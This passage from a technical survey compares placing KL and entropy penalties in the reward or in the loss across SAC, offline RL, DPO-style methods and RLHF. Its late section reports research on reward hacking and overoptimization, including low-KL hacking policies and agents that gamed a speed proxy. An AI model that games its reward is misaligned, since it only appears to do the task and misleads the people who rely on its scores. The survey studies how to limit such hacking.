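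SACZero helps separate these explanations because it removes the changing average. It matched SACLite at pushing, which suggests the moving target was the problem there. At picking and placing, it did better than SAC but worse than SACLite, so both problems were probably present.

Asad and colleagues found a larger effect in discrete SAC, a version for tasks with a fixed list of actions. It normally performs badly on Atari. Removing entropy from the critic and changing nothing else improved performance substantially across 20 games, with five seeds each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the changed method averaged 0.92, compared with 0.78 for DQN and 0.68 for PPO. The average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

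Discrete SAC still needed entropy in the actor, and scored about zero without entropy in either network. Related methods that also kept the actor close to its previous version scored as high as 1.12 without any entropy bonus, but only when the actor took ten gradient steps per update instead of one. The actor therefore needed some restraint, though not necessarily from entropy.

Including entropy in the critic hurt performance mainly when discrete SAC adjusted its temperature automatically, raising it when the policy's entropy was below a target and lowering it when the entropy was above. With a fixed temperature tuned for each game, discrete SAC could perform well with or without entropy in the critic.

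The L and R example suggests how the combination could fail. Suppose the target entropy for the first choice is 0.6 and the temperature starts at 1. With entropy only in the actor, the policy chooses R 48% of the time and has an entropy of 0.69, so the controller lowers the temperature until the entropy falls to the target. With entropy in both networks, the policy chooses R 78% of the time and has an entropy of 0.52, so the controller raises the temperature, which also raises the critic's bonus for R. The probability of R moves towards 80% and the entropy falls further, so the temperature keeps rising. This explanation is a conjecture, and Asad and colleagues did not test it.

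Their result also limits the case against critic entropy. A developer who can tune a fixed temperature may lose nothing by including entropy in the critic. In tasks where the number of future options matters, the version with critic entropy at least optimizes a well-defined objective.

### Behaviour penalties in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset. The critic may overrate actions that are not in the data, and the policy cannot try those actions to correct the error. Many methods therefore penalize divergence from the behaviour policy, the policy that collected the data, and use it as the reference policy.

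Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a framework called BRAC to compare the two placements. Their "value penalty" enters both the critic and the actor, while "policy regularization" enters only the actor. They used four simulated robots with five datasets each. For every method and robot, they tried 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength and kept the best. The table shows the published returns, averaged over the five datasets. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between policies that can be estimated from samples.

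| Robot | KL, both networks | KL, actor only | MMD, both networks | MMD, actor only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,561 | 2,233 | 2,684 | 2,412 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,169 | 6,074 | 6,300 | 6,168 |
| Hopper | 2,389 | 2,040 | 2,036 | 1,902 |
| Walker | 3,096 | 2,860 | 3,090 | 2,857 |

Including the penalty in both networks did better in every row, by 2% to 17%. A plausible reason this differs from the entropy results is that, in offline learning, a large future divergence signals that the policy is heading for states where it will rely on unfamiliar actions. A critic that includes the penalty lowers the value of actions that lead to those states, while an actor-only penalty applies only once the policy reaches them.

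The comparison makes the value penalty look somewhat better than it is. Wu and colleagues chose the best settings by testing each policy in the simulator, which a developer with only a dataset cannot do, and they found the value penalty slightly more sensitive to those settings.

A large value penalty can destabilise the critic in harder problems. *FOCAL* (Li, Yang and Luo, 2020) applied BRAC to offline meta-learning, in which one policy learns a family of related tasks and a third network infers the current task from data. On a task where a four-legged robot must walk forwards or backwards, the value penalty needed a coefficient of a million before training converged. The critic then predicted huge negative values, and its gradients exploded.

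If the penalty enters the critic with a coefficient of a million, an average divergence of 0.001 subtracts 1,000 from the reward at each step. At a discount of 0.99, the critic must then learn a value of about −100,000, and the task reward is tiny by comparison. An actor-only penalty keeps the critic's predictions on the scale of the task reward, and on a walking task they settled near the true return of about 200.

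The two results come from different tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison. On another task, in which a robot had to run at a given speed, Li and colleagues used a coefficient of 50 with the actor-only penalty and 500 with the value penalty, though the value-penalty run also used a smaller task representation. Large critic gradients also disturbed the network that identified the task, which is one reason they trained that network separately.

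BRAC uses a single coefficient for both networks, so constraining the actor more strongly also increases the critic's penalty. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) separated the two coefficients in a method called ReBRAC. Its penalty is the squared distance between the policy's action and the action in the dataset. They then removed one part of the method at a time and averaged the scores over four new seeds.

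| Penalty | Locomotion | Mazes | Robot hand | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks, separate coefficients | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| Both networks, one coefficient | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
| Actor only | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| Critic only | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |

Removing the critic's penalty lowered the score by less than one point overall, and its largest effect was about three points in the mazes. Removing the actor's penalty made most tasks impossible to learn. This happens because the critic's target for an action includes the penalties on later actions but not the one on the action itself, so without the actor's penalty no term penalizes the current action.

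These results suggest that the critic's penalty helps less than BRAC's results did. ReBRAC uses deeper networks and normalizes the critic's layers. Removing the normalization nearly halved the average score, so the normalization may already prevent much of the overestimation that a critic penalty would correct. No experiment has tested this directly.

Penalty placement accounts for very little of the gap between ReBRAC and TD3+BC, an earlier method. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) describes TD3+BC as roughly ReBRAC with a critic coefficient of zero, but TD3+BC also lacks ReBRAC's other improvements. The actor-only version of ReBRAC, which has them, scored 71.5, while TD3+BC averaged only 58.3 even after tuning.

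When Tarasov and colleagues continued training ReBRAC with new experience, they switched off the critic's penalty and gradually halved the actor's. They chose this for simplicity and did not test the alternatives. The choice is reasonable because new experience can correct the critic's errors directly.

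## Where is the penalty in DPO and its relatives?

Direct preference optimization (DPO), like offline reinforcement learning, trains on a fixed dataset. Each example pairs a preferred response, y_w, with a rejected one, y_l. DPO has no separate penalty term. The reference policy enters its classification loss through the implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), where β sets the scale. How much this restrains the policy depends on which responses the dataset contains and how often its labels disagree, so the restraint can be much weaker than that of the KL penalty from which DPO derives.

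### From the optimum to a classification loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the reward-tilted reference and rearrange its formula to give the reward:

```
r = β·log(π⋆/π_ref) + β·log Z
```

Z is a sum over every possible response, so no program can compute it. It is the same for all responses to a prompt, however, and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice, needs only that difference. It gives the probability that people prefer y_w as σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. Substituting the formula for r, with the trained policy in place of π⋆, gives the DPO loss:

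```
ρ    = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))
loss = −log σ(β·ρ)
```

The margin ρ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response. The same loss trains the reward model in ordinary RLHF, with the reward model's scores in place of the policy's scaled log-ratios. Its gradient is

```
∇loss = −β·σ(−β·ρ)·(∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l))
```

The gradient from each example raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l. Its weight, σ(−β·ρ), is one half when the policy equals the reference and shrinks as the margin ρ grows, but it stays positive, so the gradient from a single example never reduces that example's margin.

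The pull comes from examples with the opposite label. If people prefer A to B with probability p, the average derivative of the loss with respect to A's margin ρ over B is β·(σ(β·ρ) − p), which is zero when σ(β·ρ) equals p. In the earlier example, the reference gives a rare answer 10% of the time, and that answer's reward is higher by 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people then prefer the rare answer 73% of the time, and the 27% of labels that favor the common answer provide the pull. At β = 0.5 the margin settles at 2, and the rare answer gets 45% of the probability, the same as in KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

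### When DPO matches KL-regularized training

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false, when some finite reward function minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with that reward function. The model has to be correct only for that reward function to be the one behind people's choices. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the equivalence to a family of losses that replace the logistic function with other convex functions.

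These results compare exact global optima, and they hold only if the policy can represent the optimum and the data cover every response the policy might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data* that the usual claim of equivalence assumes the implicit reward is accurate for every response. Supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average over responses like those in the dataset.

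### A pair with a unanimous label

Suppose people always prefer A to B. The derivative of the loss is then β·(σ(β·ρ) − 1), which is negative at every margin, so the loss has no minimum. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 at a margin of 0 to 0.313 at a margin of 10, 0.007 at 50 and 0.00005 at 100. At β = 1, it reaches 0.00005 at a margin of 10. A larger β makes the gradient fade at a smaller margin, but B still has zero probability in the limit.

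Unanimous labels are common even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels all favor A about half the time, and a dataset with one label per pair is unanimous on every pair. Azar and colleagues trained DPO on one such dataset, which had three actions, one comparison for each pair, and one action that won both of its comparisons. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO moved all the probability to that action at every β they tried.

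With the same unanimous labels, an RLHF reward model's ideal scores would also be infinitely far apart, but in practice training leaves them finite. If A's score exceeds B's by 5, the KL penalty stops the margin at 5/β, so β still controls the result. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting of the reward model is an important source of restraint, and that DPO loses it by removing the reward model. Developers can stop DPO early instead, but the restraint then depends on the number of steps and the learning rate as much as on β.

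The problem is milder for language models than in the three-action test, because a language model uses the same parameters for similar pairs, so conflicting labels on different prompts can still limit the margins. Tang and colleagues consider the logistic loss reasonably well behaved in practice because people's preferences are almost never deterministic.

### IPO sets a finite target

Identity preference optimization (IPO), the method Azar and colleagues propose, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

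```
loss = (ρ − 1/(2β))²
```

Once the margin passes 1/(2β), the gradient reverses and pulls it back. For two answers with a unanimous preference and an evenly split reference, the preferred answer's final probability is σ(1/(2β)):

| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |

IPO derives its target from a different objective, which maximizes the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from a fixed opponent policy, minus the usual β·KL. This probability replaces the reward, so the reward term stays between 0 and 1 even when the labels are unanimous. With two answers, the effective reward gap is p − ½, where p is the probability that the first answer beats the second, so the gap is at most ½.

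IPO therefore gives a different policy from RLHF when preferences are mixed. In the example where people prefer the rare answer 73% of the time, IPO at β = 0.5 gives that answer a probability of 15%, compared with 45% under DPO. The same β restrains the policy by different amounts in the two methods. In a summarization experiment, Tang and colleagues found that the squared loss worked best with β near 1, while most of the other losses, including DPO's, worked best near 10. When they varied β and training time, the losses gave similar trade-offs between quality and KL.

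A fixed target also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, which amplifies the signal from pairs with a slight preference and weakens it for pairs with a clear one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the target is relative to the reference, so a policy can meet it and still favor the worse response. At β = 0.1, the target margin is 5 in log probability. If the reference makes the worse response 3,000 times as likely as the better one, a policy with zero IPO loss still makes it 20 times as likely.

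### Log-ratios on a dataset do not control the policy's KL

IPO limits the margin between the two responses in an example, but as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes, neither IPO nor DPO limits how far either response's own probability moves from the reference. If both probabilities fall to a thousandth of their reference values, the margin and the loss stay the same, and the lost probability must go to responses outside the pair.

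Suppose the reference gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1%. The dataset compares only A and B, people prefer A 73% of the time, and β is 1. The DPO loss is lowest whenever training has multiplied the odds of A over B by 2.72. These two policies both satisfy that condition:

| Policy | A | B | C | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the reference | 72.4% | 26.6% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Far from the reference | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% | 3.83 |

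Training approaches one of them, and which one depends on how the network generalizes. Song and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses, described by the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in these features, up to a constant. If training raises the second response over the third until their log-probabilities differ by 1, the first response rises from 33% to 67%, although no training pair contains it, and the preferred second response falls from 33% to 24%. This extrapolation is useful if the first response is the best one, but the DPO loss is just as low if it is a bad one.

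Tang and colleagues show how this gap relates to the loss-side k2 penalty. When the policy is close to the reference, the DPO loss is approximately

```
log 2 − ½·β·ρ + ⅛·β²·ρ²
```

The middle term rewards the preferred response, and the last term is a squared log-ratio penalty like k2. As with k2, if the policy itself draws the responses, the penalty has the same gradient as the reverse KL, up to a constant factor. But DPO averages over the dataset, so the term penalizes divergence only at the responses in it. The approximation also becomes inaccurate at large margins. For a unanimous pair, it has a minimum at a margin of 2/β, while the true loss has no minimum.

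Reducing the squared penalty does not always reduce the KL. Tang and colleagues show this with an example in which both the reference and the data distribution are mixtures of three bell curves, and the trained policy is a shifted copy of the reference. The squared penalty has several local minima far from zero shift, where gradient descent could stop. They also measured both quantities while training a summarization model with the squared loss. When β was large and the policy stayed close to the reference, the two rose together, the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL from about 0.3 to 30. When β was small, the squared penalty no longer predicted the KL well.

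### What online samples guarantee

In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, an optimal policy must score at least as well on the regularized objective as the reference, whose KL is zero. If rewards lie between −R and R, its average reward can exceed the reference's by at most 2R, so its reverse KL is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues prove this bound for RLHF and show that DPO and IPO have no such bound. In their counterexample, the reference never produces one of the responses. A policy can fit the implicit rewards of the other responses almost perfectly and still give that one some probability, which makes its KL infinite.

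This affects how much data each method needs. Their guarantee for DPO requires global coverage, meaning that no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as the reference does. For language models, C is at least the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is nearly vacuous. The guarantee for RLHF requires this only of policies within the KL bound, but the constant can still be very large, because a policy with a small KL can make a rare response far more likely than the reference does. The RLHF result also depends on bounded rewards. If the reward model can give arbitrarily high scores to unfamiliar text, RLHF fails on the same counterexample.

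### Adding an online KL loss to DPO

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the dataset and adds a KL loss on responses the policy has just generated:

```
loss = DPO loss + λ·mean(log π · stop_gradient(log(π/π_ref)))
```

The added product has the exact reverse-KL gradient for whole responses. It requires sampling but no labels or reward model. HyPO also splits the role of DPO's β between two coefficients, with β scaling the implicit reward and λ setting the strength of a true loss-side penalty.

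The HyPO paper compared HyPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models, three seeds and one pass through the preference data. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The KL fell by between 29% and 40%. The gain in win rate is clearer for the larger model, because the smaller model's results had standard deviations of about 2.5 points. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 49 means an average log-ratio of at least 0.9 per token, and the policy is still far from the reference.

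On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, HyPO scored 8.09, close to the 8.10 of the model before training, whereas DPO lowered the score to 7.75. PPO had higher win rates than HyPO on summarization, but it also needs a reward model and a value network.

### Supervised terms

A fix that takes less compute is to add an ordinary supervised loss to the DPO loss, usually to raise the log-probability of preferred responses. This penalizes one kind of change that the DPO loss does not. If both responses in a pair become a thousand times less likely, the DPO loss stays the same, but the supervised loss on the preferred response rises by 6.9.

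The supervised term is a forward-KL penalty in the loss when its responses are sampled from the reference policy. If it uses only preferred responses, it instead pulls the policy towards the distribution of those responses, which differs from the reference policy.

In either case it has the weakness of forward KL, which does little to discourage responses that the reference almost never gives. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that known guarantees for DPO with a supervised term rely on a convexity condition that language models do not meet, and fail without it.

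*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts a divergence inside the preference score. The score is the scaled log-ratio minus a scaled KL from the policy that generated the data to the trained policy. The divergence therefore passes through the logistic function along with the implicit reward, and the loss still uses preference pairs.

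### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues keep DPO's structure but derive the implicit reward from a stronger penalty, the reverse KL plus a chi-squared divergence. With z = π/π_ref, this changes one function in the loss:

```
DPO:          implicit reward = β·log z
chi-squared:  implicit reward = β·(z + log z)
```

For large ratios, z grows much faster than log z, so a response needs a much higher reward under the mixed penalty than under reverse KL to become far more likely than it is under the reference. If rewards span a range of R, the ratio at the optimum is at most about 1 + R/β with the mixed penalty, compared with exp(R/β) with reverse KL. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. In the earlier example, where the better answer has a reference probability of one in a million, its probability rises to 2.2% with reverse KL but only to about nine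 in a million with the mixed penalty.

This caution suits a dataset that has almost no evidence about rare responses. Huang and colleagues prove that their method performs nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy. However, their method also keeps rare but excellent responses rare. The formula also handles long responses poorly. For the earlier 500-token response with a ratio of 1,000, log z is only 6.9, so the new term dominates.

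Changing the function alone would not solve the problem with the unanimous pair, because the loss still falls as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. The algorithm also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards at twice the maximum reward, beyond which the pair contributes no gradient.

### Removing the reference policy

SimPO, a 2024 method, drops the reference policy. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and asks for a gap of at least γ:

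```
loss = −log σ(β·log π(y_w)/|y_w| − β·log π(y_l)/|y_l| − γ)
```

Here |y| is the number of tokens. A uniform reference would add the same constant to both averages, and the constants would cancel, so SimPO is also a length-normalized DPO with a uniform reference. SimPO still controls only the gap between two responses, so the uniform reference does not act as an entropy bonus. The policy stays near its starting point because of the learning rate, the length of training and the fading gradient. ORPO, also from 2024, has no reference either, but it includes a supervised loss on the preferred response, which at least stops that response from becoming improbable.

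*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared these methods on Qwen 2.5 models with shared code. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Online GRPO variant | 58.0% | Not run |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

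SimPO was the worst method at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, so these results don't settle whether a reference policy helps. Li also tested 20 versions of the DPO loss on the smaller model with five seeds each. None beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin, and only SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

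The online runs had no KL penalty, so the online method's 8.9-point lead over DPO is not evidence about where to put one. Unlike DPO, the online method trained on fresh samples with checked answers. All the DPO-type methods used β = 0.1, but the same β can restrain them by different amounts. Some of the differences came from answer format rather than reasoning, and on the harder MATH problems the five methods tested were within 0.6 points of each other. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) found a similar order on synthetic arithmetic with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where GRPO beat DPO and DPO beat supervised fine-tuning.

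### Squared losses for scored samples

The same rearrangement of the closed-form optimum also works when each response has a numerical reward instead of a preference label. At the optimum, log(π/π_ref) − r/β + log Z is zero for every response, so a developer can train the policy to make this quantity zero:

```
Δ    = log(π/π_ref) − r/β + log Z  =  log(π/π⋆)
loss = ½·Δ²
```

This is k2 with the optimal policy in place of the reference, so on fresh samples from π its average gradient is that of KL(π‖π⋆). Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the same gradient up to a factor of −β. The reward and the penalty are both inside the same square, so there is no choice to make between putting the penalty in the reward and putting it in the loss.

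The squared loss has the advantage that stale samples don't change its optimum. Changing the sampling policy changes how much each response counts, but Δ is still zero for all of them at the same policy. Suppose training keeps reusing a batch in which 80% of the samples are the rare answer from the earlier example, at β = 0.5. The squared loss still brings the probability of that answer to 45%. If the code corrects the reward term with an importance ratio but leaves a k2 penalty uncorrected, the balance between reward and penalty shifts, and the probability settles at about 14%.

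Z is unknown, but an average over several responses to the same prompt can replace it. The loss then becomes the variance of log(π/π_ref) − r/β within the group. For two responses, this variance is a quarter of (ρ − (r_w − r_l)/β)². When the reward gap is ½, this is the IPO loss up to the constant factor. Estimating Z from the group reintroduces the coverage problem. The loss depends only on the ratios between the sampled responses' probabilities, so a fixed dataset again does not constrain the total probability of all other responses.

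The squared loss was used earlier in generative flow networks, where it is called trajectory balance. These networks build objects such as molecules step by step and aim to sample each with probability proportional to its reward. According to *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026), the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models were trained with a version that uses the old policy as the anchor and the group's mean reward in place of the estimate of Z. This is consistent with Kimi's recipes, which have no reference policy.

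Fawkes and Hartford extend the result from reverse KL to all f-divergences, a broad family that includes forward KL and chi-squared. For each one they construct a loss on Δ that has the divergence's exact gradient on fresh samples and keeps the same optimum on stale ones. For forward KL, their formula gives

```
loss = exp(−Δ) − 1 + Δ = π⋆/π − 1 + log(π/π⋆)
```

This is k3, again with π⋆ in place of π_ref. The loss applies k3 to the whole target, so its optimum is still the reward-tilted reference, whereas GRPO's k3 term moves the optimum away from it.

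They tested these losses on mathematics problems with Qwen 2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and OLMo-2-7B, using samples 50 steps old. Standard GRPO could not train with that delay, and a heavily modified PPO loss gave inconsistent results across models. The new losses trained without clipping or importance ratios. The choice of divergence controlled the trade-off between reward and entropy, and forward KL kept more entropy than reverse KL. They scaled Δ by β before applying the loss, because at β = 0.005 a reward of 1 would otherwise produce factors as large as e^200. The runs lasted 300 steps with three seeds each. None put k1 in the reward with an importance ratio, which would have tested whether the squared form itself made the difference.

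## Does the placement affect reward hacking?

Reward hacking means exploiting errors in the reward to score higher without doing the intended task better. A KL penalty limits it mainly by limiting how far the policy moves, which also limits real improvement. The formula used for the penalty affects reward hacking more than the placement does. k3 in the loss, the GRPO default, does little to discourage a hack that the reference policy almost never produces, while k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss discourage the hack more strongly as the policy produces it more often. If the penalty is in the reward, the policy can also collect it as a bonus under some sampling settings.

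### Overoptimization and distance from the reference

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a policy trains against an imperfect reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. That model labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies with PPO and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

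The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the reverse KL from the initial policy, they found that this curve fitted the gold reward well:

```
gold reward = d·(a − b·log d)
```

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to the initial policy's score at d = exp(a/b), where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.

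Those runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, the researchers subtracted penalties of different strengths from the reward. The gold reward still depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so a penalized run followed the same curve and settled earlier on it, much like a run stopped early. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward. This is probably because the penalty makes the policy gain as much proxy reward as possible within a limited KL, and some of that reward is error. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

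Later results are more favourable to the penalty, but suggest that it isn't the best tool. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tuned a KL penalty for models of three sizes. Win rates rose from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model and from 26.3% to 52.8% for the largest. Penalizing the size of the gradient instead of the distance from the reference worked better for all three model sizes, most clearly when the reward model was weak. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without correcting the flaw.

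The penalty also cannot separate a hack from a correct answer that earns the same reward, since equally rewarded responses keep their relative proportions from the base model at the optimum. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives a case where this does harm. Training without a strong penalty had reduced hacks' share of the accepted answers below the base model's level. Raising β to 0.3 removed that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

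### Rare responses with huge rewards

A small KL does not guarantee little reward hacking. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average measured reward and a reverse KL arbitrarily close to zero.

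To build such a policy, pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of responses that score above t to c/t. These responses alone contribute at least c to the average reward. If the reference exceeds the threshold with probability q, the KL is roughly

```
(c/t)·log((c/t)/q)
```

With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t rises. The table compares a heavy tail, q = 1/t³, with a light one, q = exp(−t), using c = 10.

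| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | Reverse KL, heavy tail | Reverse KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

In both rows, at least 99% of the policy's responses are the same as before training, so average quality may hardly change. But if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

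Kwa and his co-authors looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL, and it would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it cannot rule out others that would raise the reward more for the same KL.

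These tests suggest that heavy tails did not cause the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that error and quality are not independent, because the features that fool a reward model also tend to make a response worse. The theorem shows that low-KL hacking policies exist, but not that training finds them. A bounded reward, such as a 0 or 1 from a checking program, rules out these policies but not ordinary hacking.

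### Chi-squared penalties

The heavy-tail construction works because reverse KL grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref. The chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the policy's samples, grows with the ratio itself. For the heavy-tailed policy in the first row of the table, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000, while the reverse KL is 0.15. The gain in average reward is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence times the reward's standard deviation under the reference. If that standard deviation is finite, a small chi-squared divergence therefore rules out a large gain.

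Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to guarantee a level of true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation ρ on the behaviour of a base policy, and say that hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under normal driving. Self-driving cars trained on it learned to block motorway on-ramps, which sped up the motorway and stranded everyone on the ramps. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, their bound is

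```
true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)) / ρ
```

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If χ² is 16, the bound is −0.5, so the policy may be hacking. In practice, the developer has to guess ρ, because the true reward is unknown.

Besides the usual penalty on differences in action probabilities, the researchers also tried one on differences in how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. For a chatbot that gives one response, the two are equivalent. The table shows median true rewards over five seeds, using the best coefficient for each method. In the RLHF task, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward.

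| Training | RLHF | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on states and actions | Equivalent to actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | Equivalent to actions | −47.6 |

In RLHF, either penalty prevented the collapse in true reward. The difference between them was 0.13, smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. In glucose control, where a program gives insulin to simulated patients, penalizing divergence in states mattered far more than which divergence was used. Slightly smaller doses at each step kept the policy's actions close to the base policy's but led to very different glucose levels.

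Placement may have contributed to that second result. The state penalty is part of the reward, so PPO penalizes each action for the unusual states that follow it. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a developer can instead add an action penalty to PPO's loss. If their action penalties worked this way, the comparison changed both the placement and the divergence.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

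DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they overoptimize too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, each at seven values of β. As the KL grew, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell for all three methods. Many of the 6.9B runs peaked after a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL kept rising. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these curves well when the win rate replaced the gold reward.

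IPO reached a lower KL than the other two methods at the same β and overoptimized less, as its finite target margin would suggest. With the largest model, its win rate barely declined. Correcting for response length changed the relation between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long answers. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted win rates well, so overoptimization is hard to notice without judging new responses.

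### What the placement changes

As a hack becomes more common than under the reference policy, a k1 penalty in the reward pushes against it with increasing strength, while the push from a k3 penalty in the loss levels off at β.

Suppose the one-in-a-million response in the earlier example is a hack, so its probability rises to 2.2% under reverse KL and 90% under forward KL. If the true reward is 1 for a normal response and 0 for the hack, the average true reward is 0.98 under reverse KL and 0.10 under forward KL. If the reference already hacks 10% of the time, most responses end up being hacks under either penalty.

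Forward KL also removes the protection that light tails gave. A policy that starts hacking 1% of the time has a forward KL of about 0.01, however rare the hack was under the reference. In the construction above, the forward KL is therefore about c/t, which shrinks to zero as t grows, for both light and heavy tails. With any unbounded reward, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a negligible forward-KL penalty. This derivation is new and unpublished, and it treats the response as a single action, whereas GRPO applies k3 to each token.

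By the formula, k2 in the loss has the same pull as k1 in the reward, so a developer can keep the penalty in the loss and still restrain rare hacks. However, two effects described in earlier sections depend on how the training code handles each placement. A penalty in the reward can discourage an ordinary token that leads into a hack, but a per-token penalty in the loss does not. Once a hack earns full reward almost every time, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also weakens a penalty in the loss relative to the reward.

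The main comparisons of placement do not test these predictions. Shah and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Tang and Munos, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* all used mathematics or code tasks with checkable answers when they trained on a reward. They measured stability, accuracy and drift, and a method that does well on these measures could still exploit a learned reward model. A direct test could use Gao and colleagues' design to train policies against a small proxy reward model with k1 in the reward, k2 in the loss or k3 in the loss, tune β for each, and compare gold rewards at equal KL.

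### InstructGPT's pretraining term

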